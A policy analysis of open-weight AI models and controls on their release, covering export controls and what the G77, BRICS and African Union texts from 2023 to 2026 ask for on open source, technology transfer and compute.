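# Developing countries, open-weight AI models and controls on their spread

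## Open weights, release restrictions and the groups that speak for developing countries

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developing countries, speaking through the Group of 77 (G77), BRICS and the African Union, have asked for open models, technology transfer (the passing of equipment, knowledge and skills to another country) and access to the computing power that AI runs on. Some governments and AI developers want to hold back the most capable models because people could use them, for instance, to break into computer systems or make a pathogen. The central issue in the dispute is that nobody can take back a model once others have downloaded it. This prevents a foreign government or company from revoking the access of a ministry or university that has a copy, but it also means that people who would misuse the model keep theirs.

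### What a user actually holds

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a release open when they have shared the weights but withheld the training data and much of the code. Many people who use AI have none of these. They type into a website, or their software sends requests to a company's servers through an API (a way for one program to call another), and the company runs the model on machines it chooses. So "access to AI" can mean quite different things.

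| Form of access | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can adapt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a company's servers | The company, or a government with power over the company | The company; outsiders see only what goes in and what comes out | The company; customers only within the options on sale |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody, beyond the user and whoever supplies the user's machines | Anyone can examine and test the parameters, though not the data behind them | Anyone with the skill and some chips |
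| Weights with the code and data information | As for downloaded weights | Anyone can also study how the developer trained the model | Anyone can modify it, and a group with enough chips can build it again |

Adapting a downloaded model mostly means fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. A health ministry might do this to improve a model's answers in a local language. Someone else might do it to stop the model refusing dangerous requests, which Özcan and colleagues say takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. A licence is less effective at preventing misuse than the ability to switch a model off would be. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

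Strictly, an open-source AI model is one released with the code and the information about its data that people need to study and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published a similar definition for AI, and many models marketed as "open" don't meet it. Without the code and data information, a country that has a model's weights still depends on the developer for new versions, and is left with an ageing model if the developer stops publishing them. Diplomats and journalists rarely distinguish between open-source and open-weight models. Fortune (2026), for example, described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as open-source, using the term loosely to include open-weight models.

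Downloading Kimi K3 does not provide the hardware needed to run it. Moonshot gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, those would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, several times the memory of a single AI chip. Running the model for a whole civil service takes many chips, a building to house them and a steady supply of power. Compute is the field's term for the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train or run AI models. Small models need much less of it. Among the ten most downloaded text models on the repository Hugging Face in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. The dispute over release concerns the largest models, and mainly frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability at a given date.

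### Where access can stop

A release restriction is any decision by a developer or a state to withhold a model's weights or limit who may use the model. It is only one way to keep AI from someone. The five main points where a government or company can intervene are chips, cloud services, weights, use through a company's servers, and technical knowledge.

Chips are the easiest to police because they are physical objects, a handful of firms design and make nearly all of the advanced ones, and customs officers can stop shipments at a border. A customer who can't buy chips can rent time on them from a cloud provider, which can refuse the customer or cut off the service later. Rules written for shipments of goods don't work well for renting, since a customer in Nairobi may be using a machine in Virginia.

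A developer controls a model's weights until it publishes them or a thief copies them. A company controls hosted use for as long as it keeps the model on its own servers, and this control can be much more selective. The company can refuse accounts by country, check identities, or block help with particular tasks while selling everything else. Technical knowledge is the hardest to contain, because it is in research papers and in the minds of engineers, who change jobs and countries.

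A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over those weights and how they are used, but chips and cloud services can still be controlled. A government that worries about open models may therefore rely more on chip controls, and a country that receives an open model may find that it now depends on whoever supplies the machines instead of on an American or Chinese AI company.

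### Export controls

Much of the restriction on releasing model weights is a private business decision, and a company that keeps its weights secret to protect its profits needs no law to do so. An export control, by contrast, is a law requiring permission before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Typically a government publishes a list of items, and an exporter who wants to sell a listed item applies for a licence. Officials consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

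Many of the listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and harmful or military uses. Officials usually say they control these items to prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or private actors. Exporting states also coordinate their lists through supplier groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree among themselves what not to sell.

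Under the US "deemed export" rule, technology can be exported without leaving the country. An engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States or has similar protected status. The rule treats knowledge as travelling with the person who has it. Applied to AI, it can cover everyday software at ordinary companies. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note on the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises firms to trace even indirect use, such as a sales platform or coding tool that passes an employee's requests to a controlled model in the background.

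US export law generally does not cover technology and software that their owner has already made public, so a licence requirement on weights is a tool for the period before release. This is one reason the argument over open-weight models is more urgent than arguments over chips. A government can tighten a chip rule later, but it can do very little about a model once someone has published it.

### The G77, BRICS and the African Union

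Seventy-seven developing countries formed the G77 in 1964, at the first United Nations conference on trade and development, to bargain as a bloc. The group kept its name as it grew and now lists 134 members. The list includes China, but the Chinese government says it supports the group and is not a member, so the group usually signs as "the Group of 77 and China". The chair rotates every year among African, Asian, and Latin American and Caribbean countries. Members settle their positions by consensus and set them out in declarations by ministers or leaders, statements that the chair reads out at the UN, and draft resolutions for the General Assembly. None of these is legally binding. But the members make up more than two thirds of the UN, so a draft resolution they all support will pass and become a General Assembly recommendation.

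BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) welcomed Indonesia as a member and named ten "partner countries", including Nigeria, Malaysia and Vietnam. Counts of the full members vary because Saudi Arabia, which was invited in 2023, has been slow to confirm that it joined. India's World's *The Delhi Meeting* lists eleven members, while some news reports list ten. BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. It works by consensus, so any single member can block a joint declaration, as The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) explains. The declarations that leaders adopt are political commitments that no court can enforce.

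The African Union, by contrast, rests on a treaty and has its own institutions. Its 55 members are every African state in the UN, plus the Sahrawi Republic. The heads of state meet as the Assembly, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly can issue regulations and directives that bind the members, as well as declarations and recommendations that don't. Foreign ministers meet as the Executive Council, and a Commission of permanent officials drafts most of the papers. The Union can also propose conventions, which bind the states that ratify them. A continental strategy gives governments direction but commits them to little until they pass laws and budgets at home. A paper by officials or invited experts may carry the Union's emblem before any minister has agreed to it, so it's worth checking who approved a text.

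The memberships overlap heavily. All the African states in the UN belong to the G77, and South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia sit in all three bodies. Russia belongs only to BRICS. The members' interests still differ widely. China builds and publishes leading models, the Emirates can pay for data centres on a scale that Ethiopia can't, and most G77 members do neither. A consensus text among such countries will tend to contain only what none of them objects to.

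### One year of BRICS texts

The 2026 BRICS foreign ministers' meeting, which India chaired, shows why the kind of text matters. The ministers met in New Delhi in May but failed to agree on a joint statement because, as Raja Mohan (2026) explained in *India's BRICS Challenge*, they were sharply divided over the conflict in the Middle East. India instead issued a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), which is the chair's account of the meeting. It's easy to mistake for a joint statement, because many paragraphs begin "The Ministers reaffirmed" or "The Ministers condemned" and only paragraph 21 mentions "differing views among some members". TV BRICS made this mistake in its headline, *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement*. The chair's statement is good evidence of what ministers discussed and probably of what most of them accept,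 including its passage on making AI resources more accessible, but the other members haven't adopted it.

In September BRICS leaders did adopt a joint text, the New Delhi Declaration, after back-channel talks to bridge the gap between Iran and the Emirates, so its contents are a BRICS position. In it they called for international cooperation to improve access to AI resources and mitigate risks, and committed themselves to carrying out their 2025 statement on AI governance, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). The 2025 statement backed open-source AI models, as The Guardian (Nigeria) reported in *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*, so it is fair to say that BRICS supports open-source AI.

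The open-source AI zone for BRICS countries is a proposal by one member, China. Its president, Xi Jinping, told the summit that China would lead the zone's creation, as reported in Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). His speech is strong evidence of what China intends, but no evidence of what India or Brazil has accepted. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a digest of a Japan Times report, notes that the leaders' declaration does not explicitly endorse the plan. The omission may reflect reluctance or merely the timetable, since the leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday and Xi spoke on Sunday.

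### Technology denial

Critics of export controls often accuse the states that impose them of technology denial, meaning that controls presented as security measures keep other countries technologically behind or dependent. The accusation combines two claims that people tend to make together. The first, about motive, is that the state imposing the control wants to preserve its lead and is using security as a pretext. The second, about effect, is that the control leaves other countries behind or dependent.

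The claim about motive and the claim about effect can each be true without the other. Officials may sincerely fear that a model will help someone make a weapon, and their rule may still deprive a hospital in Accra of a useful tool. Or officials may set out to hold a rival back and fail, because the rival builds its own version or buys one elsewhere. Evidence of motive includes what officials said and wrote when they made the rule, whether they passed over a narrower rule that would have dealt with the danger, and whether they exempted friendly countries that pose the same risk. Evidence of effect includes refused licences, prices, delays, and what would-be buyers managed to get instead.

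BRICS texts and speeches also differ on this point. In the Rio declaration, the BRICS leaders condemned "unilateral coercive measures" contrary to international law. This UN term, used mainly by developing countries, refers to sanctions and similar pressure without Security Council authority. The leaders said the harms of such measures included "deepening the digital divide". They objected to the measures' legality and effects but did not address motive. China went further at the 2026 summit. According to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform, it criticised countries that use blacklists, closed ecosystems and technology curbs to disrupt global AI supply chains, which comes close to an accusation about motive. This criticism came from one member, which is also the main target of American chip controls.

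## What the G77 and BRICS ask for

The G77 and BRICS base most of their case for access to AI on development. They argue that poorer countries need AI to develop, and that the gap between them and the countries that lead in AI is widening. They also argue that countries that did nothing to create the gap shouldn't be denied access by rules they had no part in writing. This argument doesn't assume that officials who restrict technology act in bad faith.

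### The case for access

A country with too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers could gain a lot from software that can do part of their work. In Geneva in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) listed stronger schools and health systems, more productive farms and better public services among the possible benefits. The Group of 77 (2023) had earlier cited a UN report's estimate that AI might contribute $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that estimate does not show how much would reach poorer countries.

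The group fears that little of it will, because a few countries and companies hold most of what is needed to benefit from AI. The Group of 77 complained in its statement of 8 May 2026, the fullest account of its position, that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control the data, infrastructure and computing power. Two months later, it cited a preliminary report by the UN's new scientific panel on AI, a body of independent experts, in support. According to the group, the panel found that computing infrastructure, models and expertise remain highly concentrated.

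The G77 said in July that the next divide will increasingly be about "the capacity to shape technology". Even if AI gets cheaper, a ministry may buy more of it from a foreign company every year and still be unable to correct the model's mistakes in a local language, because the company decides which languages are worth the effort. The G77 therefore doesn't want developing countries to remain "mere consumers" of AI, and asks for universities, research centres and regulators as well as the technology.

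The argument about rules is about fairness, because a technical standard for AI can shut out a country that can't afford to comply with it, even if the drafters didn't intend that. On 13 May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) warned against standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement" and asked for a larger part in writing them. BRICS leaders have a similar complaint about international rules in general. Their New Delhi Declaration, reprinted in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), calls for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decision-making.

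In their 2025 statement on AI governance, BRICS leaders also wrote that all countries, whatever their stage of development, "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". This is a stronger claim than saying that countries need AI, because a state must justify blocking access to something others have a right to, whereas it may choose whether to help a country in need.

The G77 and BRICS make a good case that restrictions would disadvantage people who had little say in them. Whether the restrictions are still justified depends on how much harm they prevent, which the groups seldom discuss. Their argument also doesn't necessarily favour open-weight models. A government that wants AI for its clinics might do as well with subsidised chips, trained staff or cheap use of a company's servers, and the G77 has said far more about money, skills and infrastructure than about openness.

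### Early requests in New York and Havana

In May 2023, during UN talks on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, the Group of 77 asked diplomats to "consider and evaluate the need for" a better international technology framework. The framework might give developing countries "preferential access" to advanced technologies and work towards "ending discriminatory restrictions". The request was tentative and covered advanced technologies generally, and the group did not name any specific restriction or any state imposing one.

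The word "discriminatory" covers some controls on AI but not others. A rule that lets Germany but not Ghana buy a chip discriminates between countries, while a developer that refuses to publish a model's weights for anyone does not. So a diplomat could accept the 2023 request in full and still think that the weights of the most dangerous models should stay unpublished, provided that customers in every country could use the models on the same terms.

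In September 2023 G77 leaders met in Cuba and adopted the Havana declaration on science, technology and innovation. They supported open-source models but didn't mention AI, as Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* points out. They also didn't mention cybersecurity or cybercrime. Digital Watch suggested that this support could shape how the G77 negotiates over AI. That was a reasonable guess, but the declaration shows only a general liking for open technology, not what 134 governments thought about publishing the weights of a frontier model.

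### The 2024 resolution on capacity-building

The UN General Assembly addressed open models more directly in a July 2024 resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping a country develop its own skills, institutions and equipment. China drafted the resolution, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, so the G77's members, the United States and its allies all agreed to it.

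The Assembly named both benefits and risks of open models in this resolution. That is useful evidence of where governments agree, though it doesn't commit anyone to publish or withhold a particular model. A government that wants to restrict a release would depart from a text it accepted if it treated open models only as a danger. Because China put the resolution forward, governments that want everything published can't dismiss the risk as a Western invention.

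In July 2026, the G77 called the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI "landmark" and said that later UN work on AI builds on them, but it did not repeat the point about open models.

### Requests to the new UN bodies

Most of the group's later requests come from talks on two new UN bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. When talks on the bodies' terms began in January 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) spoke of missing infrastructure, connections and skills, but didn't ask for technology transfer. Several sentences came almost unchanged from the May 2023 statement, including the closing warning that AI could widen the digital divide. Delegations reuse agreed language because any new phrase might need clearing with 134 governments, so new phrases usually deserve more attention than repeated ones.

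Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 for eight months, and the General Assembly adopted the terms in August 2025. The group welcomed the result in its statement of 26 August, but its delegate said nobody should take its flexibility for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Capacity-building was the first of these priorities. The others were procedural: a fair role in nominating experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continued control by governments.

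The Group of 77 (2025) brought technology transfer into the talks the next month, at the launch of the Dialogue, where it also asked for capacity-building, affordable financing and fair access to data. It wanted the panel's advice to help developing countries "foster technological autonomy". This is close to what people now call AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and govern AI without another state or company being able to cut off its access.

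By January 2026 the group was linking talks on AI rules to support for developing countries. The Group of 77 (2026) said discussions of AI governance "must be accompanied by" money, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". This wording puts the main duty on rich countries but leaves room for transfers between developing ones, including from China. The group did not threaten to withhold its cooperation.

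The organisers then proposed an agenda for the Dialogue. In April the Group of 77 (2026) asked for more on financing, including a Global Fund on AI that the proposal had left out, and on AI's use of energy, water and minerals. It also asked that the Dialogue consider how unilateral coercive measures affect developing countries' capacity to develop AI and benefit from it. Because many G77 delegations are small, it asked the organisers not to schedule sessions at the same time. It also requested an update on travel support.

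On 8 May, the Group of 77 called for better access to "data, computing resources, foundational models, and digital public goods", and said this access must be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". Foundational models are large, general models that others adapt to particular tasks. The group also mentioned energy supply and broadband, without which a country can't make much use of a data centre or a downloaded model.

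None of the group's eight statements on the panel and the Dialogue, from January 2025 to July 2026, contains the words "open source". The closest is a request for digital public goods in one of them. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, includes open AI models among such goods, along with open-source software and open data. The G77 therefore asks for open models only indirectly, as one item in a list. In the same statement, it called for "open and inclusive technological ecosystems", which could mean open weights or little more than a market open to newcomers.

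At the Dialogue's July meeting in Geneva, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed four areas of work. It wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation and to support institutions as well as training courses. It asked governments to put into practice the "innovative voluntary financing options" described in a report by the UN Secretary-General. It also wanted the Dialogue to connect policy talks with partnerships and practical help, and the UN's AI bodies to work together more closely. The group included technology transfer under capacity-building but set no terms for it. These proposals would be easier for a rich country to accept than the demands in May, since donors could choose not to contribute to voluntary financing.

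### The price of technology transfer

At a meeting on 8 May 2026, the Group of 77 asked for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms". At another meeting five days later, it asked for transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", which is a bigger request. Concessional loans have below-market interest rates, so concessional technology transfer would mean getting technology for less than the owner could charge elsewhere. Preferential terms are better than those other buyers get.

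Governments that own valuable technology, or whose companies do, tend to prefer the phrase "mutually agreed terms" because it lets the owner refuse. BRICS foreign ministers used it in May 2026, in a paragraph on manufacturing and supply chains in the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*. In the paragraph on biodiversity, the ministers urged developed countries to provide money and technology to developing ones, but the paragraph on AI contains no such demand. China may be one reason, since a rule that obliged the owners of AI technology to share it cheaply would bind Chinese companies too.

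Concessional transfer also raises a practical problem that the G77 hasn't addressed in its statements. Companies own most of the technology, so a government that promised to pass it on cheaply would have to pay them, compel them, or offer something of its own, such as time on a public supercomputer. Open-weight models avoid part of this problem because the developer has already given the weights away. But the G77 also asks for engineers, teachers and machines, which don't come with the weights.

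### Unilateral coercive measures

The April 2026 request is the Group of 77's most direct link between sanctions and AI, but the group asked only that the Dialogue consider the effects of unilateral coercive measures. It didn't say which measures it meant. No treaty defines the term, which diplomats use most often for sanctions against particular states, such as Cuba or Iran. Some governments would apply it to controls on chips or models and others wouldn't, so the vague wording allowed all of them to support the request.

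In May the Group of 77 used broader, milder language. It said measures that "restrict technology flows" or impose undue constraints on access to knowledge risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". Such measures needn't be sanctions or discriminate between countries. The description would cover an export control on chips, and might cover a law against publishing certain weights. But by asking for such measures to be examined, the group accepts that some may be justified.

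The Group of 77's speech in Geneva in July, its most public on AI, no longer mentioned coercive measures or restrictions on technology, although the US order barring foreign nationals from two AI models was only weeks old. Perhaps the members couldn't agree on a response in time, or perhaps they wanted the first Dialogue to go smoothly.

BRICS has been firmer about sanctions. The chair's account of the May 2026 ministers' meeting repeats the Rio declaration's condemnation of coercive measures that are "contrary to international law". The ministers also called for their elimination and said that BRICS members neither impose nor support such unlawful sanctions. Like the G77's request, the condemnation covers AI controls only if one agrees that they are coercive and break international law, and a state that controls exports for security reasons would deny both.

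### BRICS and the limits of its support for open source

The leaders' 2025 statement on AI is the main BRICS text on the subject, and BRICS (2025) stressed its importance in the opening paragraphs of the Rio declaration. The statement contains the clearest endorsement of open source by either the G77 or BRICS. In it, the leaders "encourage open-source development" and scientific cooperation, "in line with national policies and priorities". The last phrase lets each government decide how far to go. India could require a licence before a developer publishes a powerful model, and China could forbid the export of one, and both would still be consistent with the statement.

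The leaders argued that openness helps countries build up their own research and industry, and that it allows outsiders to "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe AI systems. The second is a fair safety argument, but they didn't mention that the same access lets people remove a model's safeguards.

They also encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". A small model for crop diseases or Portuguese legal documents would fit this description well, but the largest frontier models would not. A government could therefore follow this advice fully and still oppose the release of the few models that worry people most.

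On hardware, the leaders supported cooperation to ease access to "AI technology and critical components", presumably including chips, though they didn't name them. They also wanted to avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains. They mentioned technology transfer in a passage on intellectual property, where they sought to balance owners' rights, transparency and the public interest. They didn't request concessional terms in the statement.

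Sovereignty is a theme throughout the statement, and it can support either side of the dispute over release. The leaders affirmed every country's right to set its own AI rules and to "foster technological autonomy". A country that depends on a foreign company for its AI can use this principle to ask for weights that nobody can switch off, while a country where a powerful model is built can use it to justify keeping the model within its borders.

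In 2026, BRICS added little on open models. The chair's statement in May pairs wider access to AI resources with "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and the leaders adopted very similar language in September. According to webindia123's account of the New Delhi Declaration, they opened with the same sentence about AI's "immense opportunity", praised the same meetings in India and Shanghai, and brought in open source by committing themselves to the 2025 statement. They linked the promise of AI mainly to economic growth, which is also the theme of the one sentence on AI in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026).

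In September, the leaders also recognised the importance of protecting intellectual property rights when developers train AI on protected work, webindia123 reports, and called for fair payment to the owners, with respect for the needs of developing countries. This could make strictly open-source AI harder to produce, because its developers have to describe their training data, which shows rights holders whom to charge. It matters much less for open-weight models, whose developers usually don't disclose their data.

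### The texts side by side

| Text | Open source | Technology transfer | Compute | Unilateral restrictions | Severe misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77, May 2023 | No mention | "Preferential access" to advanced technologies | Need for stronger digital infrastructure, especially internet connections | "Ending discriminatory restrictions" | No mention |
| G77 Havana declaration, September 2023 | Support for open-source models, without reference to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
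| G77, January, August and September 2025 | No mention | Requested in September, without terms | Concern about infrastructure in general | No mention | General reference to managing risks |
| G77, January 2026 | No mention | "In particular from developed to developing countries" | Concern about infrastructure in general | No mention | No mention |
| G77, April 2026 | No mention | No mention | Finance for infrastructure | Request to consider the effects of unilateral coercive measures | No mention |
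| G77, 8 May 2026 | Only through "digital public goods" and "open" ecosystems | "On fair and equitable terms" | Access to computing resources and foundational models | Measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined" | "Systemic risks"; misuse for surveillance and manipulation |
| G77, 13 May 2026 | No mention | "On concessional and preferential terms" | Infrastructure development | No mention, beyond a warning about governance rules that create barriers | Human oversight, without reference to severe harm |
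| G77, July 2026 | No mention | Requested, without terms | Computing capacity named as part of the divide | No mention | Human oversight, without reference to severe harm |
| BRICS leaders' AI statement, July 2025 | Encouraged, "in line with national policies and priorities" | Balanced against intellectual property | Access to "critical components" | Wish to avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains | Computer attacks and other malicious uses; "prudent approach" to AGI |
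| BRICS chair's statement, May 2026 (not adopted by members) | Only through the 2025 statement | "Mutually agreed terms", in a paragraph on industry | Access to "AI resources" | Condemnation of unilateral coercive measures | "Potential risks"; malicious software, in a paragraph on digital security |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 (from press accounts) | Through the 2025 statement | None reported for AI | Access to AI resources | Concern about unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures | Potential risks in general |

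The New Delhi entry on unilateral restrictions comes from Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026), which reports that the leaders thought such measures distort trade and conflict with World Trade Organization rules. That is an objection to protectionism. Export controls are also non-tariff measures, but governments that control AI exports would rely on the security exception in trade rules.

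### Silence on severe misuse and loss of control

In its eight statements on the panel and the Dialogue, the G77 does not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, or AI systems that escape human control. It did say on 8 May 2026 that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", which amounts to a request for binding rules of some kind. But the harms it described were bias, exclusion, surveillance and manipulation. Governments and large companies cause many of these with systems they already control, so withholding a model's weights from the public would do little to prevent them.

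BRICS leaders came closer to the subject in 2025, when they called for developers to design AI so that its misuse for fraud, computer attacks and other crimes can be detected and prevented. This is hard to reconcile with the leaders' support for open source, because developers can't see what people do with a model on their own machines. The leaders' statement covered only non-military uses of AI, which may partly explain why it didn't mention weapons.

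The leaders also asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They warned that "a few actors" could control it and make everyone else dependent on them. They wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" over AI but didn't discuss how humans might lose it. People who mainly fear concentrated control will see publishing model weights as part of the solution, while those who mainly fear misuse will think it adds to the danger.

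The G77's silence is weak evidence of what its individual members believe, because a single objection could have kept the subject out, and a small delegation with a few minutes to speak will use them on money and skills. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, all G77 members, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident.

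The Group of 77's statements suggest that severe misuse is not among its top priorities. In April 2026 the group listed the subjects it found missing from the Dialogue's agenda, and severe misuse wasn't among them. That is weak evidence on its own, since the agenda already had a place for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. But at the May session on that theme, an obvious occasion to raise catastrophic risks, the group instead discussed standards, human rights, jobs, human oversight, corporate accountability and the environment.

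A government that wants to hold back a frontier model therefore can't claim the G77's support, and its opponents can't say the group has judged the danger too small to justify a restriction. The G77 has never said in these statements what it would want in exchange if a particular model were too dangerous to publish. Its members did accept in the 2024 resolution that open models carry risks, which gives negotiators a starting point.

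## What African Union bodies ask for

The foreign ministers of the African Union's member states, meeting as the Executive Council in Accra in July 2024, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Union's main text on AI. It is therefore an agreed position, though it doesn't bind the members. In it the ministers ask for data, computing power, trained people and money, but not for open models. The words "open source" appear once, in the phrase "utilization of basic open source or robotics", in a list of things schools might teach alongside coding and critical thinking.

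### Data, compute, skills and foreign dependence

The ministers gave much more attention to data than to models. Developers can't build good speech or translation tools for many African languages because too little text and audio exists to train them on. The ministers also thought the spread of generative models in English "threatens African cultural systems and linguistic diversity". They proposed regional pools of data, easier sharing between member states, and more public datasets.

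They also complained that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africa's population. This complaint is in tension with the call for open datasets, since a foreign company can train on an open collection of Yoruba recordings as easily as a Nigerian start-up can. The strategy leaves each government to decide which data to publish and which to protect.

The African Union reported that in 2023 Africa had 15% of the world's people but 1.8% of its large data centres, and that existing centres met about a tenth of the continent's demand. Few universities have suitable chips, and power cuts are common. The ministers recommended studying what infrastructure is needed and holding forums to encourage investors, but set no target for chips or data centres.

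The skills plans start in primary school and extend to people already at work. They include separate programmes for school dropouts and unemployed graduates, training for judges, journalists and diplomats, and policies to stop specialists from leaving.

The strategy describes foreign dependence as a political risk as well as an economic one. The ministers warned that "external influence from AI technologies developed outside Africa" may undermine national sovereignty and civil liberties. They therefore wanted AI development to rely mainly on investment by African governments and companies, but they also asked foreign donors to help with data, compute and skills. They also wanted partnerships with companies to give public services access to advanced AI.

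### What the phases require of governments

The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase (2025 and 2026), governments are to write national AI strategies, set up bodies to oversee AI and start raising money, while the Union is to create an advisory board and choose centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028.

Most of this work falls to the member states, which have "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy. When the ministers adopted the strategy, only six member states had a stand-alone AI strategy of their own: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The African Union promised to adapt its support to each country's circumstances.

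### Safety and security risks in the strategy

The ministers wrote that AI systems in Africa must be safe and secure, which means that "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them". They were probably thinking of people breaking into a hospital's or a bank's system, because the surrounding sentences are about data breaches. Read literally, though, the requirement would rule out every open-weight model, because anyone can download one.

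The ministers' list of threats, which draws on a British government paper, includes cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images, illegal surveillance and synthetic media that erodes trust in government. It also includes "physical security risks as Generative AI becomes embedded in more physical systems", such as critical infrastructure and military equipment. A separate passage covers autonomous weapons and the danger that faulty predictions could escalate a conflict. The ministers didn't mention biological or chemical weapons.

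The ministers made two recommendations that go further than anything in the G77's statements on the new UN bodies. They wanted the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but didn't describe these risks. They also proposed an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies.

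Such a board would review a powerful system before anyone built it, earlier than most release restrictions would apply. The ministers didn't say whether the board could refuse permission, and it would have no obvious authority over a company in California or Hangzhou. Still, a government that proposes prior review of large AI systems at home would find it hard to argue that all prior review abroad is illegitimate.

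### Later texts on development

The Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published a roadmap in February 2025 to help governments carry out the strategy. A panel of African scientists and other experts prepared it, and unlike the strategy, it does not have the backing of a meeting of ministers. The panel was blunter about dependence than the strategy was. It wanted Africa to "break technological dependency" through local research institutes and start-ups, supercomputing centres on the continent and an African Union investment fund for AI. It still sought some things from abroad, including technology transfer between African and European AI centres.

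In May 2025 the AU Commission, Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa. According to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025), participants from over 40 African countries declared AI a strategic priority and committed to developing infrastructure, datasets, compute, skills and research. The Commission's deputy chair, Selma Malika Haddadi, said Africa had about 1% of the world's AI compute and called for shared regional centres running on renewable power. Academics and company representatives took part alongside heads of government, so the dialogue's communiqué carries political weight but isn't a decision by an AU organ.

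AU officials have praised open models, but no adopted AU text includes that view. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa’s Digital Economy* (2025) covers a session at the June 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting. Adil Suleiman, a senior policy adviser at the Union, described open-source AI as transparent and affordable for a continent with few resources. Barbara Glover, who works with the panel behind the roadmap, argued that young developers could use it without waiting for governments to build supercomputers.

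Digital Watch reports that Suleiman also wanted African governments and communities to control which parts of AI they accept. Kojo Boakye of Meta, which publishes the Llama models, objected that control could stifle young Africans' ingenuity. Meta had an obvious interest in this argument, and the moderator questioned how open Llama really was. Suleiman's position shows that an official can favour open models and still want a government to be able to keep some out.

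About fifty African governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025 at the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in Kigali. They adopted it themselves, so it isn't a decision of the AU Assembly or Executive Council. Its best-known proposal is a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa.

In February 2026 the AU Assembly made two decisions related to AI. It named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Union's champion for AI and digital health, and chose a 2027 theme that pairs air transport with "new technologies for continental integration". Neither decision includes guidance for governments on open models or restrictions on them.

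### The Peace and Security Council

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states and deals with conflicts, first devoted a meeting to AI in June 2024. In its *Communiqué* (2024), the Council asked African governments to "advocate for equal access and utilization" of AI products and services for developing countries. It also called for a Global Compact on Artificial Intelligence and asked the AU Commission for a study of AI's effects on peace and security and a paper setting out a common African position.

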